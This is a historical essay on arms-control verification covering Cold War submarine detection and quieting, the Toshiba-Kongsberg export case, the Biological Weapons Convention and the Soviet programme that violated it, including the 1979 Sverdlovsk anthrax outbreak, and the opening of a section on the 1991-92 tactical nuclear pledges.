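Miasnikov applied the equation to three model submarines, which he called noisy, quiet and very quiet, with source levels of 140, 120 and 100 decibels at 30 hertz. The noisy one resembles a Second World War submarine. For a calm, deep ocean, he put the background noise at 55 decibels, the array gain at 12, the threshold at −14 and other losses at 5. The very quiet submarine's sound can therefore lose 100 − 55 + 12 + 14 − 5 = 66 decibels to spreading and still be detected. Spherical spreading causes that much loss in 2 kilometres. The quiet submarine's sound can lose 86 decibels, which corresponds to 20 kilometres of spherical spreading. Miasnikov's best-case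 detection range for it is about ten times that, because the deep ocean bends sound and refocuses it near the surface every 55 to 65 kilometres.

| Model submarine | Deep ocean, towed hydrophones | Shallow sea, towed hydrophones | Shallow sea, hydrophones on the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (140 decibels) | Over 1,000 km | Under 100 km | 5–40 km |
| Quiet (120 decibels) | 180–210 km | 3–10 km | 2–8 km |
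| Very quiet (100 decibels) | 1–2 km | 0.3–0.5 km | 0.1–0.3 km |

These ranges are for 30 hertz and for conditions that favour the hunter. Higher frequencies carry better in shallow water, where Miasnikov thought a hunter towing hydrophones might hear the quiet submarine at 30 kilometres in exceptionally good conditions. In a wind of 10 metres per second, that range would fall to about 300 metres. Miasnikov did not know the real source levels, which navies keep secret, so the table is better evidence of how steeply range falls as submarines get quieter than of how far away anyone could hear a particular submarine.

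### The American listening network

In 1951 the United States laid a test line of hydrophones on the seabed off the Bahamas. By 1958 similar lines, known as the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), ran along both its coasts and off Hawaii. Each of the original lines had 40 hydrophones along 1,000 feet of cable, at a depth where the ocean channels sound over long distances. The cables led to stations on shore that searched the signals for steady tones.

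In 1961 the network followed one of the navy's own missile submarines, the George Washington, across the Atlantic. In July 1962 a line off Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland and Britain. The network did less well against diesel submarines, which are loud only when they run their engines to recharge their batteries. Cote notes that the five Soviet submarines sent to support operations in the Caribbean during the Cuban Missile Crisis went undetected until they met American forces there.

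The navy knew that the Soviet Union could make much of the SOSUS network useless by building quieter submarines. Acting on a SOSUS contact could therefore reveal too much, just as acting on a decoded German message in the Second World War could reveal that the Allies were reading the code. Intelligence officials were reluctant to pass SOSUS data to the fleet. When aircraft and submarines followed up a contact, they used only passive sensors so that the Soviet crew would not notice. Crews also practised on friendly or neutral ships, including diesel trawlers, which sound much like a submarine recharging its batteries.

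For about two decades the Soviet Union did little to make its submarines quieter. Between 1958 and 1968 it put 55 first-generation nuclear submarines to sea, all with two reactors, two fast-turning propellers and a double hull that made noise at speed. The second generation, from 1968, was still easy to hear. As late as 1976 the navy's technical experts expected the new Delta missile submarines to be much quieter, and lost credibility when they were not. Part of the reason was that the Soviet navy of the 1960s cared more about speed than stealth, according to a Russian naval article that Miasnikov cites in the appendix on submarine noise in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

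The Soviet Union did learn of its weakness, from John Walker, an American navy communications specialist who began selling secrets to Moscow in the late 1960s. In his interview for International Security, Austin Long said that the Soviet Union then radically changed its submarine programme, building missiles with a much longer range so that its submarines could stay close to home, protected by the rest of the fleet. The dates only partly support this. The first Delta submarines went to sea with such missiles in 1973, but Soviet engineers had started work on the missile in the mid-1960s, before Walker's first contact with Soviet intelligence. Walker's information better explains the Soviet navy's later decision to assign its best attack submarines to guard the missile submarines. American analysts could not explain that decision until the FBI arrested Walker in 1985.

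The Victor III, which entered service in 1978, was the first Soviet submarine to surprise the Americans with its quietness. They did not realize until 1981 how much quieter it was than they had estimated. The Akula followed in the mid-1980s and was nearly as quiet as the American submarines then in service. It could evade SOSUS, and one participant in the search for Akulas recalled that it took "the entire Navy" to find and track a single one.

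### When to show a secret advantage

Green and Long used this contest to test their argument that a state can reveal a secret capability without losing too much if it has substitutes and the rival would be slow to respond. They add that revealing is useful mainly in long peacetime competitions. A rival that backs down in a crisis may repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later, whereas a revelation in peacetime can push it into decisions that are hard to reverse, such as what kind of fleet to build.

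In the 1960s, America's ability to track Soviet missile submarines met neither condition. It gave the United States a warning of war that few other sources could provide, and American officials thought the Soviet Union could quieten its submarines without much trouble, so they kept it secret. By the 1980s, Long told International Security, officials had become confident that Soviet shipbuilders would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew why they needed to. Admirals began to describe American capabilities openly in Congress. On at least three occasions, according to Cote, the navy sent its entire attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to impress Moscow.

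It is hard to tell how much these displays achieved. Most outside analysts doubted that American submarines could find many Soviet missile submarines near the Soviet coast, yet the Soviet navy behaved as though they could, which fits Green and Long's argument. But the navy had begun to pull back in the 1970s, before most of the publicity, and it already had Walker's information. American confidence in Soviet backwardness was also misplaced for the Akula, although the missile submarines remained louder.

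In the published reply, *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed the risk of technological diffusion, in which a demonstration meant for one rival may teach other countries what is possible. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argued that states do not face a strict choice between concealing and revealing, since they can show what a weapon does and hide how it works. He also warned that a weapon nobody practises with may fail in use. The exercises against trawlers were one way to avoid that problem.

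None of this was arms control, because the United States asked for nothing in return for what it revealed. It wanted the Soviet Union to spend more on defending its submarines and less on threatening American shipping.

### What the treaties counted

The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 did limit submarines, through a protocol that set ceilings on hulls and launch tubes:

| | Modern missile submarines | Launch tubes on submarines | Tubes allowed without giving up older launchers |
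|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 710 | 656 |
| Soviet Union | 62 | 950 | 740 |

To exceed the last figure, a country had to dismantle an equal number of launchers on old submarines or in land-based missile silos from before 1964. National technical means were enough to check this, because launch-tube hatches are visible from above.

The limits affected Soviet behavior. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling the old silos that its new submarine tubes were replacing. It admitted the delay in the Standing Consultative Commission and finished the work some months later. Late in the decade it began cutting the missile compartments out of older submarines so that new ones could enter service under the ceiling. The United States stayed at its existing 41 submarines and 656 tubes, as it had already planned.

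A ceiling on noise reduction would have been much harder to check. By Miasnikov's estimate, a submarine travelling to its patrol area makes 15 to 20 decibels more noise than one moving slowly in its quietest mode, and wear adds about 5 decibels over its life. Inspectors would therefore have had to record each submarine at sea, at an agreed speed. The recordings used to check compliance would also have helped an adversary find the submarine, by showing which tones to listen for. American submarines spent years following Soviet ones to collect such recordings.

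The two governments also had little reason to limit submarine noise. A missile submarine that nobody can find can still retaliate after a surprise attack, so its owner has less need to fire early in a crisis. Later agreements did not limit noise either, nor did the 1991 pledges that removed nuclear cruise missiles from submarines.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after their warships had harassed each other with mock attacks and near-collisions. It governs behaviour rather than weapons. It bans simulated attacks and requires ships to stay well clear of each other and to keep a safe distance when watching others. Its only mention of submerged submarines is a requirement that ships exercising with them show the international warning signal. It sets no minimum distance between submerged submarines and has no rule against one trailing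 another. Most of its rules depend on crews being able to see or signal to each other, and a submarine that announced itself would lose the protection of hiding.

### Zones closed to submarine hunters

A more ambitious idea was to reserve parts of the ocean for one side's missile submarines and keep the other side's antisubmarine forces out. Soviet officials publicly called for such zones, and some Western academics proposed limiting the number of attack submarines or banning them from Soviet patrol areas. They worried that a country losing its missile submarines in a conventional war might fire its remaining missiles before it lost those too. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics, revived the proposal in February 1993.

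Linton Brooks, a former submarine captain who had led the American delegation in the final phase of the START I talks, replied that year with three objections. First, no sensible planner could count on finding all or even most of Russia's missile submarines, whereas a surprise attack could destroy missiles in silos all at once. Second, submarines would be lost one at a time over days or weeks, and no single loss would be serious enough to justify starting a nuclear war. Third, peacetime patrols near Russia helped the United States understand normal Russian operations, which made it less likely to misread them in a crisis.

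The second objection is weaker than it looks. According to Cote, one purpose of the American strategy of the 1980s was to shift the nuclear balance steadily during a conventional war, to press Moscow to stop fighting. Gradual losses would give Soviet leaders time to think, as Brooks says, but they would also see their ability to retaliate shrinking, and the strategy could work only if that worried them.

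Brooks also reported that Soviet negotiators made no serious attempt to restrict anti-submarine warfare in nine years of START talks, despite what their government said in public. He attributed this to the Soviet Union's reliance on land-based missiles, which made submarines an afterthought. He had an interest in defending his old service's freedom to operate, but he was well placed to know what the other delegation had asked for.

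The zones would also have been hard to police. To prove that an American submarine had entered one, Moscow would have had to reveal what its sensors had detected and where. Washington had the same difficulty with coded missile tests. If the Soviet navy failed to detect the submarine, Moscow would not have known about the violation.

American submarines continued to operate near Russian bases after the Cold War. In February 1992 the USS Baton Rouge collided with a Russian Sierra-class attack submarine in the Barents Sea, near Murmansk. On 20 March 1993 the USS Grayling hit a Delta-class missile submarine, also in the Barents Sea. Miasnikov saw such accidents as a consequence of quieting, since two quiet submarines in shallow water may not hear each other until it is too late to turn. In a later appendix on detection ranges, he calculated that if an operator needs 100 seconds of sound to be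 sure of a contact, a slow-moving target will travel another 250 metres before the operator notices that it has changed course. He concluded that a submarine could not safely trail another for long unless it could hear the other from about 10 kilometres away. He estimated that in most conditions the newest Russian missile submarines could be heard from no farther away than that.

The collisions count against Brooks's third objection, because patrols meant to prevent misunderstandings twice caused an incident between nuclear powers. Miasnikov proposed agreements to restrict submarine operations near foreign territorial waters and in the patrol areas of missile submarines, but the two governments have never published such an agreement.

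### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Western governments also tried to keep Soviet submarines loud by controlling exports. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. The committee had no founding treaty and did not need consent or information from the Soviet Union.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could move along nine axes, which allowed them to carve big, curved propeller blades precisely. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. CoCom rules prohibited the sale, so the exporters told the Japanese authorities that they were shipping a simpler model. The machines arrived at a shipyard in Leningrad in late 1982 and 1983. No Western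 government noticed at the time, and CoCom learned of the sale only in late 1985, from a former employee of a trading company that had helped arrange it.

The legal penalties in Japan were mild. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, roughly $16,000, and gave two of its managers suspended prison sentences. The government banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. Congress was harsher. In 1988 it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, with some exceptions, and barred both parent companies from American government contracts for the same period. The chairman and the president of Toshiba had already resigned.

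American officials blamed the sale for the new quietness of Soviet submarines. The sale cannot explain the quietness of the Victor III, which was at sea in 1978, three years before the contract and more than four before the first delivery. The type of noise the submarine made also suggests another cause. In 1984 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the U.S. Navy, told Congress that hydrophones tuned to low frequencies, including the propeller's blade tone, could still find a Victor III. Cote infers that Soviet engineers had by then quietened the machinery, probably with rafts like the Thresher's, but not yet the propeller.

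The machines may well have helped quiet the Akula, whose blade tone was much fainter. The first Akula entered service at the end of 1984, late enough for the new machines to have cut its propeller. But they were probably one cause among several. A Norwegian police investigation in 1987 found that companies in other Western countries, including France, had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools in the 1970s. Miasnikov attributes the progress of the 1980s to a tenfold improvement in the precision of gears, shafts and propellers, along with active noise suppression. He cites specialists who claimed that better gears alone reduced noise by 30 to 40 decibels. That figure is probably too high for a whole submarine, since he estimates the entire difference between the Yankee class of the late 1960s and the Akula at 25 to 30 decibels.

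The sale therefore didn't start Soviet quieting, though it may have sped up its last stage. Export controls on propeller machines could do little about the rafts, which Soviet engineers apparently developed themselves, or about what Moscow had learned from Walker. In 1965 Robert Morse, an Assistant Secretary of the Navy, said there was "no real magic in the technology" of American quieting and that he expected the Soviet Union to adopt it eventually. The Soviets took more than a decade to do so, mostly because quieting demands careful work on thousands of parts. CoCom could at best prolong that delay. Later export controls on advanced chips rest on a similar hope of delay.

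### New sensors and the quietest submarines

Quieting protects a submarine only against hydrophones. A submarine also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, leaves a wake and reflects laser light. Aircraft have carried magnetic detectors since the Second World War, but they have to fly low and almost directly over the target, because the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A detector a thousand times more sensitive therefore reaches only ten times as far. In 2025 Chinese researchers reported testing a quantum magnetometer, an extremely sensitive magnetic sensor, towed behind a drone off the coast of Shandong. They mapped the magnetic field over a small patch of sea, which is much easier than finding a submarine on patrol. A laser can scan a wider area from higher up, but seawater quickly absorbs and scatters its light.

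Better computing makes hydrophones more useful, but the ocean limits how much. In Miasnikov's equations, listening ten times as long adds 5 decibels of sensitivity. An operator who needs 1,000 seconds would therefore need almost three hours to gain another 5 decibels, and by then the submarine and the water around it would have changed.

Adding more sensors probably threatens submarines more than improving each sensor. The Barents Sea covers about 1.4 million square kilometres. If a drone or buoy can hear a submarine at 10 kilometres, about 4,500 of them would cover the sea, ignoring overlap. Making the submarine 20 decibels quieter would cut that range to 1 kilometre, assuming spherical spreading, and raise the number needed to about 450,000. Even the smaller network would be hard to maintain in waters that the Russian navy patrols, but a line across a narrow strait or outside a naval base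 would need far fewer sensors.

Governments still behave as though missile submarines can hide. Stefanick (2025) notes that they carry a significant fraction of the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States, China and Russia, and all three countries are building more of these submarines. A new submarine is meant to serve for decades, so their navies evidently expect concealment to last. They could be wrong, and a navy that could track the other side's submarines would probably not announce it.

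## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme that broke it, 1969 to 1992

Governments have banned biological weapons outright in a treaty without inspections, although outsiders cannot count these weapons the way they can count missile submarines in port. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, just as it was starting the largest biological weapons programme any country has run.

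### The Geneva Protocol

After poison gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, governments promised in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use gas or "bacteriological methods" in war. This first ban still allowed them to make and store such weapons, as Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky pointed out in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (1991).

Many governments, including the British, French and Soviet ones, also attached reservations. They considered themselves bound only towards other parties, and not towards an enemy that used the weapons first. For them the Protocol was a promise not to use the weapons first, which gave them a legal reason to keep them for retaliation. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

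The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in 1928 and ordered work on biological weapons the same year. In February 1938 its defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country still adhered to the Protocol but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an enemy that used them first. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the other Soviet leaders thought this a gross indiscretion. Voroshilov had revealed that the Soviet Union had the weapons, though he had not admitted to violating the Protocol.

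### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

By the late 1960s the U.S. Army had stockpiled two lethal bacteria, three microbes meant to incapacitate, and two toxins, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. It also kept diseases for use against crops. The Vietnam War had already made these programmes unpopular. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, expected the criticism to grow and asked for a review in April 1969.

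The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarized the results that October in *U.S. Policy on CW–BW*. They found little military use for biological weapons. Nobody could reliably predict the effects of an attack or confine them to the target. Retaliation in kind would come too late, because the victims would have to notice the attack, identify the attacker, and then wait for the disease to spread among the enemy. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant. The staff saw a possible advantage only in using incapacitating agents first, against a poor country without defences or any means of escalating. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

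The weapons were also cheap, and the staff thought almost any industrial country could make them. A rich nuclear power had reason to discourage them, because they could give weaker states a way to threaten its cities. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been a colleague of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, argued that America's main interest was to keep other countries from acquiring biological weapons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) describes the studies Meselson gave Kissinger on the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness.

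On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological warfare, without asking any other country to do the same. He also wanted the credit, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this.

The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited the programme to defensive research but allowed work on "offensive aspects" where necessary to determine what defences the country needed. To outsiders, such work can look much like weapons research.

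The order did not settle what to do about toxins, which are poisons that organisms produce but that cannot reproduce themselves. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making them. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons too, whether the toxins came from organisms or from chemical synthesis.

The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, with American and foreign journalists watching. An inventory of the stocks to be destroyed included 220 pounds of anthrax. The Defense Department planned to cut its biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million. It also gave up the laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and part of the site became a cancer research centre.

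The destruction was not quite complete. In 1975 a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies learned that the CIA had kept a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's orders. Even a president who wanted to disarm had failed to eliminate all of his own government's stocks, and it took an inquiry by another branch of government to discover them.

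### What the Convention requires

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical weapons in the same treaty, which the United States refused because it wanted to keep a chemical deterrent. On 30 March 1971 Moscow gave way and submitted its own draft ban on biological weapons and toxins. The same day, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger that the Soviet move apparently rested in part on an expectation that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol.

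The two superpowers submitted identical texts on 5 August 1971, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the result in December by 110 votes to none. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. These are its main obligations, from the text in the State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* and toxin weapons:

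| Article | Obligation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire agents or toxins beyond what peaceful purposes justify, or weapons to deliver them | It lists no agents or quantities and does not mention research |
| II | Destroy existing stocks, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months | Nobody has to declare a stock or prove its destruction |
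| V | Consult one another and cooperate to solve problems | It sets no procedure or deadline |
| VI | Cooperate with any investigation the UN Security Council starts after a complaint | A permanent member can veto the investigation |

Article I defines the ban by purpose, so a flask of anthrax is legal in a laboratory that tests vaccines but illegal in one that develops bombs. This definition kept the treaty from obstructing medicine and covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. But an inspector who found the flask would still have to establish what it was for.

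The complaint procedure was weakest against the countries that mattered most. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain could each use a Security Council veto to block an investigation.

The British draft would also have banned using the weapons in any circumstances, which would have closed the loophole in the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet draft left this ban out, and the American government did not insist on it, reasoning that a country forbidden to possess a weapon cannot use it.

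The United States accepted the lack of inspections for much the same reasons that Nixon had given up the weapons. In *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, Kissinger told the president in 1971 that on-site verification could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". All agencies considered a complaint procedure adequate because the weapons had questionable utility. Binding other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone also served American interests.

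American officials also thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections. The chief American negotiator, James Leonard, called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross, 2021). France abstained in the General Assembly, partly because it considered the controls inadequate, and China dismissed the Convention as a "sham".

Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the superpowers deleted a provision for on-site verification from the British draft. But according to Kissinger's memorandum, neither draft had such a provision, though both provided for investigations under UN auspices.

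### The Soviet programme

By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months after agreeing on the text of the ban. Zilinskas dates it to some time between 1969 and 1971. On both accounts, the decision came before the Soviet Union signed the ban.

Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the new programme, recalled that the older one was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unimportant, much as Nixon's advisers did. Soviet biology had also fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

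The revival owed much to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He wanted money for his field and probably concluded that the quickest way to rebuild Soviet biology was to stress its military value. Former colleagues said he wrote to the party leadership in 1970 or 1971, urging it to use the new biotechnology for weapons. He supposedly joked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal. Ovchinnikov's main ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who had promoted biological weapons since the 1940s.

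The international situation helped them. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in most important weapons, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. Zilinskas suggests that nuclear weapons seemed poorly suited to responding to small incursions along a border thousands of kilometres long. The Soviet delivery systems for biological weapons could not reach the continental United States except for Alaska, so Leitenberg thinks the likely targets were in Europe and China.

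The ministries of defence, agriculture and health each had one of the programme's four main branches. The fourth was Biopreparat, a new organization that claimed to make medicines and other civilian products. Together the branches ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were to start mass production if a major war seemed near. A ban that requires states to destroy stocks is hard to enforce against such plants, because a plant without any stock can look like an idle drug factory.

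Estimates of the number of employees vary widely, partly because they count different things. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, gives a total of 65,000, including support staff. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put the total at about 60,000, of whom roughly half worked for Biopreparat. The sites also did real civilian work, so it is hard to say how many of these people worked on weapons.

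Much of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Documents from 1986 to 1992 confirm that the Politburo knew about the programme. No comparable documents from the early 1970s have become public, so the leadership's motives are less certain than the violation itself.

### What Soviet officials believed about the United States

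Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but many probably had no reason to doubt them. Alibek later said that he had believed in the American programme until he joined a Soviet inspection of American sites in December 1991 and saw no sign of it.

The United States had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to pass on claims that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971. The operation ended by the middle of that year, probably too late to keep the claims from reaching the people deciding on the Soviet programme.

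Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the operation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers contain no mention of the operation, and Soviet intelligence never located an American weapons site. But his book with Zilinskas suggested that the false stories may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

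The documents' omissions prove little about 1971, since the earliest of them date from fifteen years later. But Ovchinnikov did not need the double agent, because he could argue that the Pentagon was bound to use genetic engineering eventually, a prediction nobody in Moscow could have disproved.

American openness did not dispel the suspicion either. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Petrovsky complained that the visit had been superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it. A tour of one closed laboratory also could not rule out another elsewhere. Later Soviet and Russian accounts claimed that the work had moved to universities and private companies, which no visit to an army base could refute. After 1975,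 the CIA's secret collection gave the sceptics some evidence.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of the Soviet intelligence services must have seen that the American programme had ended, but they did not necessarily tell the generals and planners below them. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces and their suppliers get money. The people doing the work may therefore have sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating, and some of those in charge may have found that belief convenient.

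### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals. The military had a closed microbiology site there, Compound 19, but did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. The KGB confiscated hospital records.

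News reached the West that autumn, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a plausible cover story because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region and people can catch it by eating infected animals. Soviet doctors later reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. American intelligence suspected an airborne release from the compound, but the United States never took a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

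Meselson investigated the outbreak for years. He discussed it with Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, and in 1988 some of them came to the United States to present their account. At the time, he found it plausible that meat had caused the outbreak, which shows that even an expert could not tell what had happened from what the officials chose to show.

The best medical evidence survived because two local pathologists had hidden their notes and tissue samples from the KGB. They had examined 42 of the victims and found the worst damage in the chest, around the lymph nodes that drain the lungs. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, Meselson (1993) reported their conclusion that the victims had inhaled the spores.

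The source of the spores was still unexplained when Meselson went to the city in 1992 and 1993 with a team that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. They started from an official list of people who had died, visited cemeteries, and interviewed survivors and victims' families about where each person had lived and worked. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died.

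The investigators mapped where the patients had been during the day. Most had been within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19, a military laboratory, to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would not have produced cases in a straight line from the laboratory.

Several victims were army reservists whose classes in the affected area had begun on Monday 2 April, and the first patients fell ill on 4 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown along the strip from the north on 2 April. Meselson and colleagues concluded that an aerosol had escaped from the compound that day and caused the outbreak.

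The official death toll of 64 was nearly right, but the official cause was false. The 1994 study does not by itself show what the compound was making or why, because defensive laboratories also handle anthrax, and a leak from one would not violate the Convention. Former participants in the programme identified the site as a weapons production plant. After the accident, the military moved that work to Kazakhstan.

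### The defectors and the visits

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March.) Pasechnik told British and American officials about the size of the programme and its civilian cover. By then the programme had been violating the treaty for more than fourteen years.

The two governments protested to Moscow in private in the spring of 1990. President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and other senior officials raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Politburo documents prove that he knew it did, although his generals habitually lied to him too. The leadership had discussed the problem since November 1986, but the proposal was to destroy the stocks and keep the rest of the programme. Gorbachev was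 also losing control of the country and, by 1991, depended on hardliners.

In 1992 Alibek, who had been more senior than Pasechnik, left for the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's leader since the Soviet collapse, had already admitted under American pressure that the programme existed and promised to abolish it. He issued a decree to that end in April, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had been Communist Party chief at the time. But he kept the officers who had run the programme, and further defectors reported that work was continuing.

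In September 1992 the United States and Britain obtained a written commitment from Russia, the Trilateral Statement. It allowed reciprocal visits to non-military biological sites at any time and promised similar arrangements for military ones. British and American experts visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited American and British sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. One Pfizer plant, in Indiana, had been built for biological weapons during the Second World War. Russian officials claimed this showed that the United States had kept a reserve capacity, roughly the purpose of the Soviet Union's own idle factories.

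The visits never reached Russia's military laboratories. The three governments could not agree on rules for such visits, and the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who dragged out the discussions, and Yeltsin, who had lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. The Defence Ministry had strong reasons to resist. Inspectors would have learned about Russia's defences and its past work, and might have discovered any weapons work still under way. As of 2014 the three main military sites remained closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia could say whether or when the offensive programme had ended.

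American and European programmes paid former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to do peaceful research. In return, the foreign partners gained regular access to these civilian sites, which diplomacy had failed to secure. Leitenberg considers this good evidence that the institutes had changed their work. The approach succeeded partly because the institutes, unlike the army's laboratories, were short of money and had little left to protect.

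### Whether the treaty changed anything

The Convention disarmed hardly any country, although its critics say that it disarmed only the honest ones. The United States had destroyed its military stocks before the treaty entered into force, and Britain and Canada had announced that they had no biological weapons. The Soviet Union, which had the most to give up, expanded its programme.

Coe and Vaynman's condition for a closed deal shows why this was likely. A secret programme like the Soviet one does not reveal its success, so the version of the condition without the first λ fits best. If outsiders also have almost no chance of detecting a failed attempt, τ is close to zero. The left-hand side then disappears, which leaves

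k ≥ δλ(W − V)

For a ban to hold, a state must expect to lose at least as much as it would gain by trying to build the weapon. A ban that nobody can check therefore restrains only states for which the weapon is not worth the effort. The United States was such a state in 1969, and its officials assumed that the Soviet Union would reach the same conclusion. Both countries had a nuclear deterrent, but a scientist seeking funds and a general with a career in the field persuaded the Soviet leadership that biological weapons would bring a large gain.

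Defenders of the treaty reply that it made biological weapons illegitimate, which in the model would raise k. The Soviet case gives them some support. In 1938 Voroshilov could boast in public that his country had the weapons. Half a century later Gorbachev denied this to foreign leaders, and Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme rather than defend it. The Soviet Union also had to disguise dozens of sites and could not openly threaten anybody with the weapons made there. The treaty did not stop the programme, but it made the weapons less useful for coercion and gave Washington and London a legal basis for their protests.

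The convention's effect on other countries is harder to judge. More than a hundred had joined by 1991, and few of them are known to have had a programme, but most may never have wanted the weapons. In 1969 the American staff knew of no nation that considered biological weapons an important part of its security. France refused to sign the convention but banned the weapons under its own law in 1972. South Africa joined in 1975 and started a secret programme in the early 1980s. Iraq, which had signed in 1972 but not ratified, built a larger programme that UN inspectors later uncovered.

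The conduct of the United States is the strongest sign that the ban had some force of its own. From 1980 onwards, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention. In 1987 it resumed production of chemical weapons, which no treaty then prohibited it from possessing, but it never resumed production of biological weapons. Doubts about their military value explain part of the difference, but to match the Soviet programme the United States would also have had to withdraw from the Convention or break it.

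## The unverified nuclear pledges of 1991 and 1992

In the autumn of 1991 President Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised on television to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had by then spent more than a year denying that his country had a biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin added Russian pledges in January 1992. The leaders signed no treaty on these weapons, and neither side gained inspection rights. Yet both countries' stocks of short-range weapons fell by about three quarters within ten years.

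The pledges are a useful comparison with the other cases because the smaller nuclear warheads are very hard to count. Unlike a broken cipher, though, a warhead is just as effective after a rival learns about it.

### Weapons too small to count

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. During the Cold War they included artillery shells, land mines, bombs and warheads for short-range missiles. The United States relied on them to offset the larger conventional forces it expected to face in Europe.

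The missile treaties had counted launchers instead of warheads. That method did not work for these weapons, because the launcher was often an ordinary gun, aircraft or torpedo tube. The American Tomahawk cruise missile came in nuclear and conventional versions that looked much the same, and the same ships could carry both.

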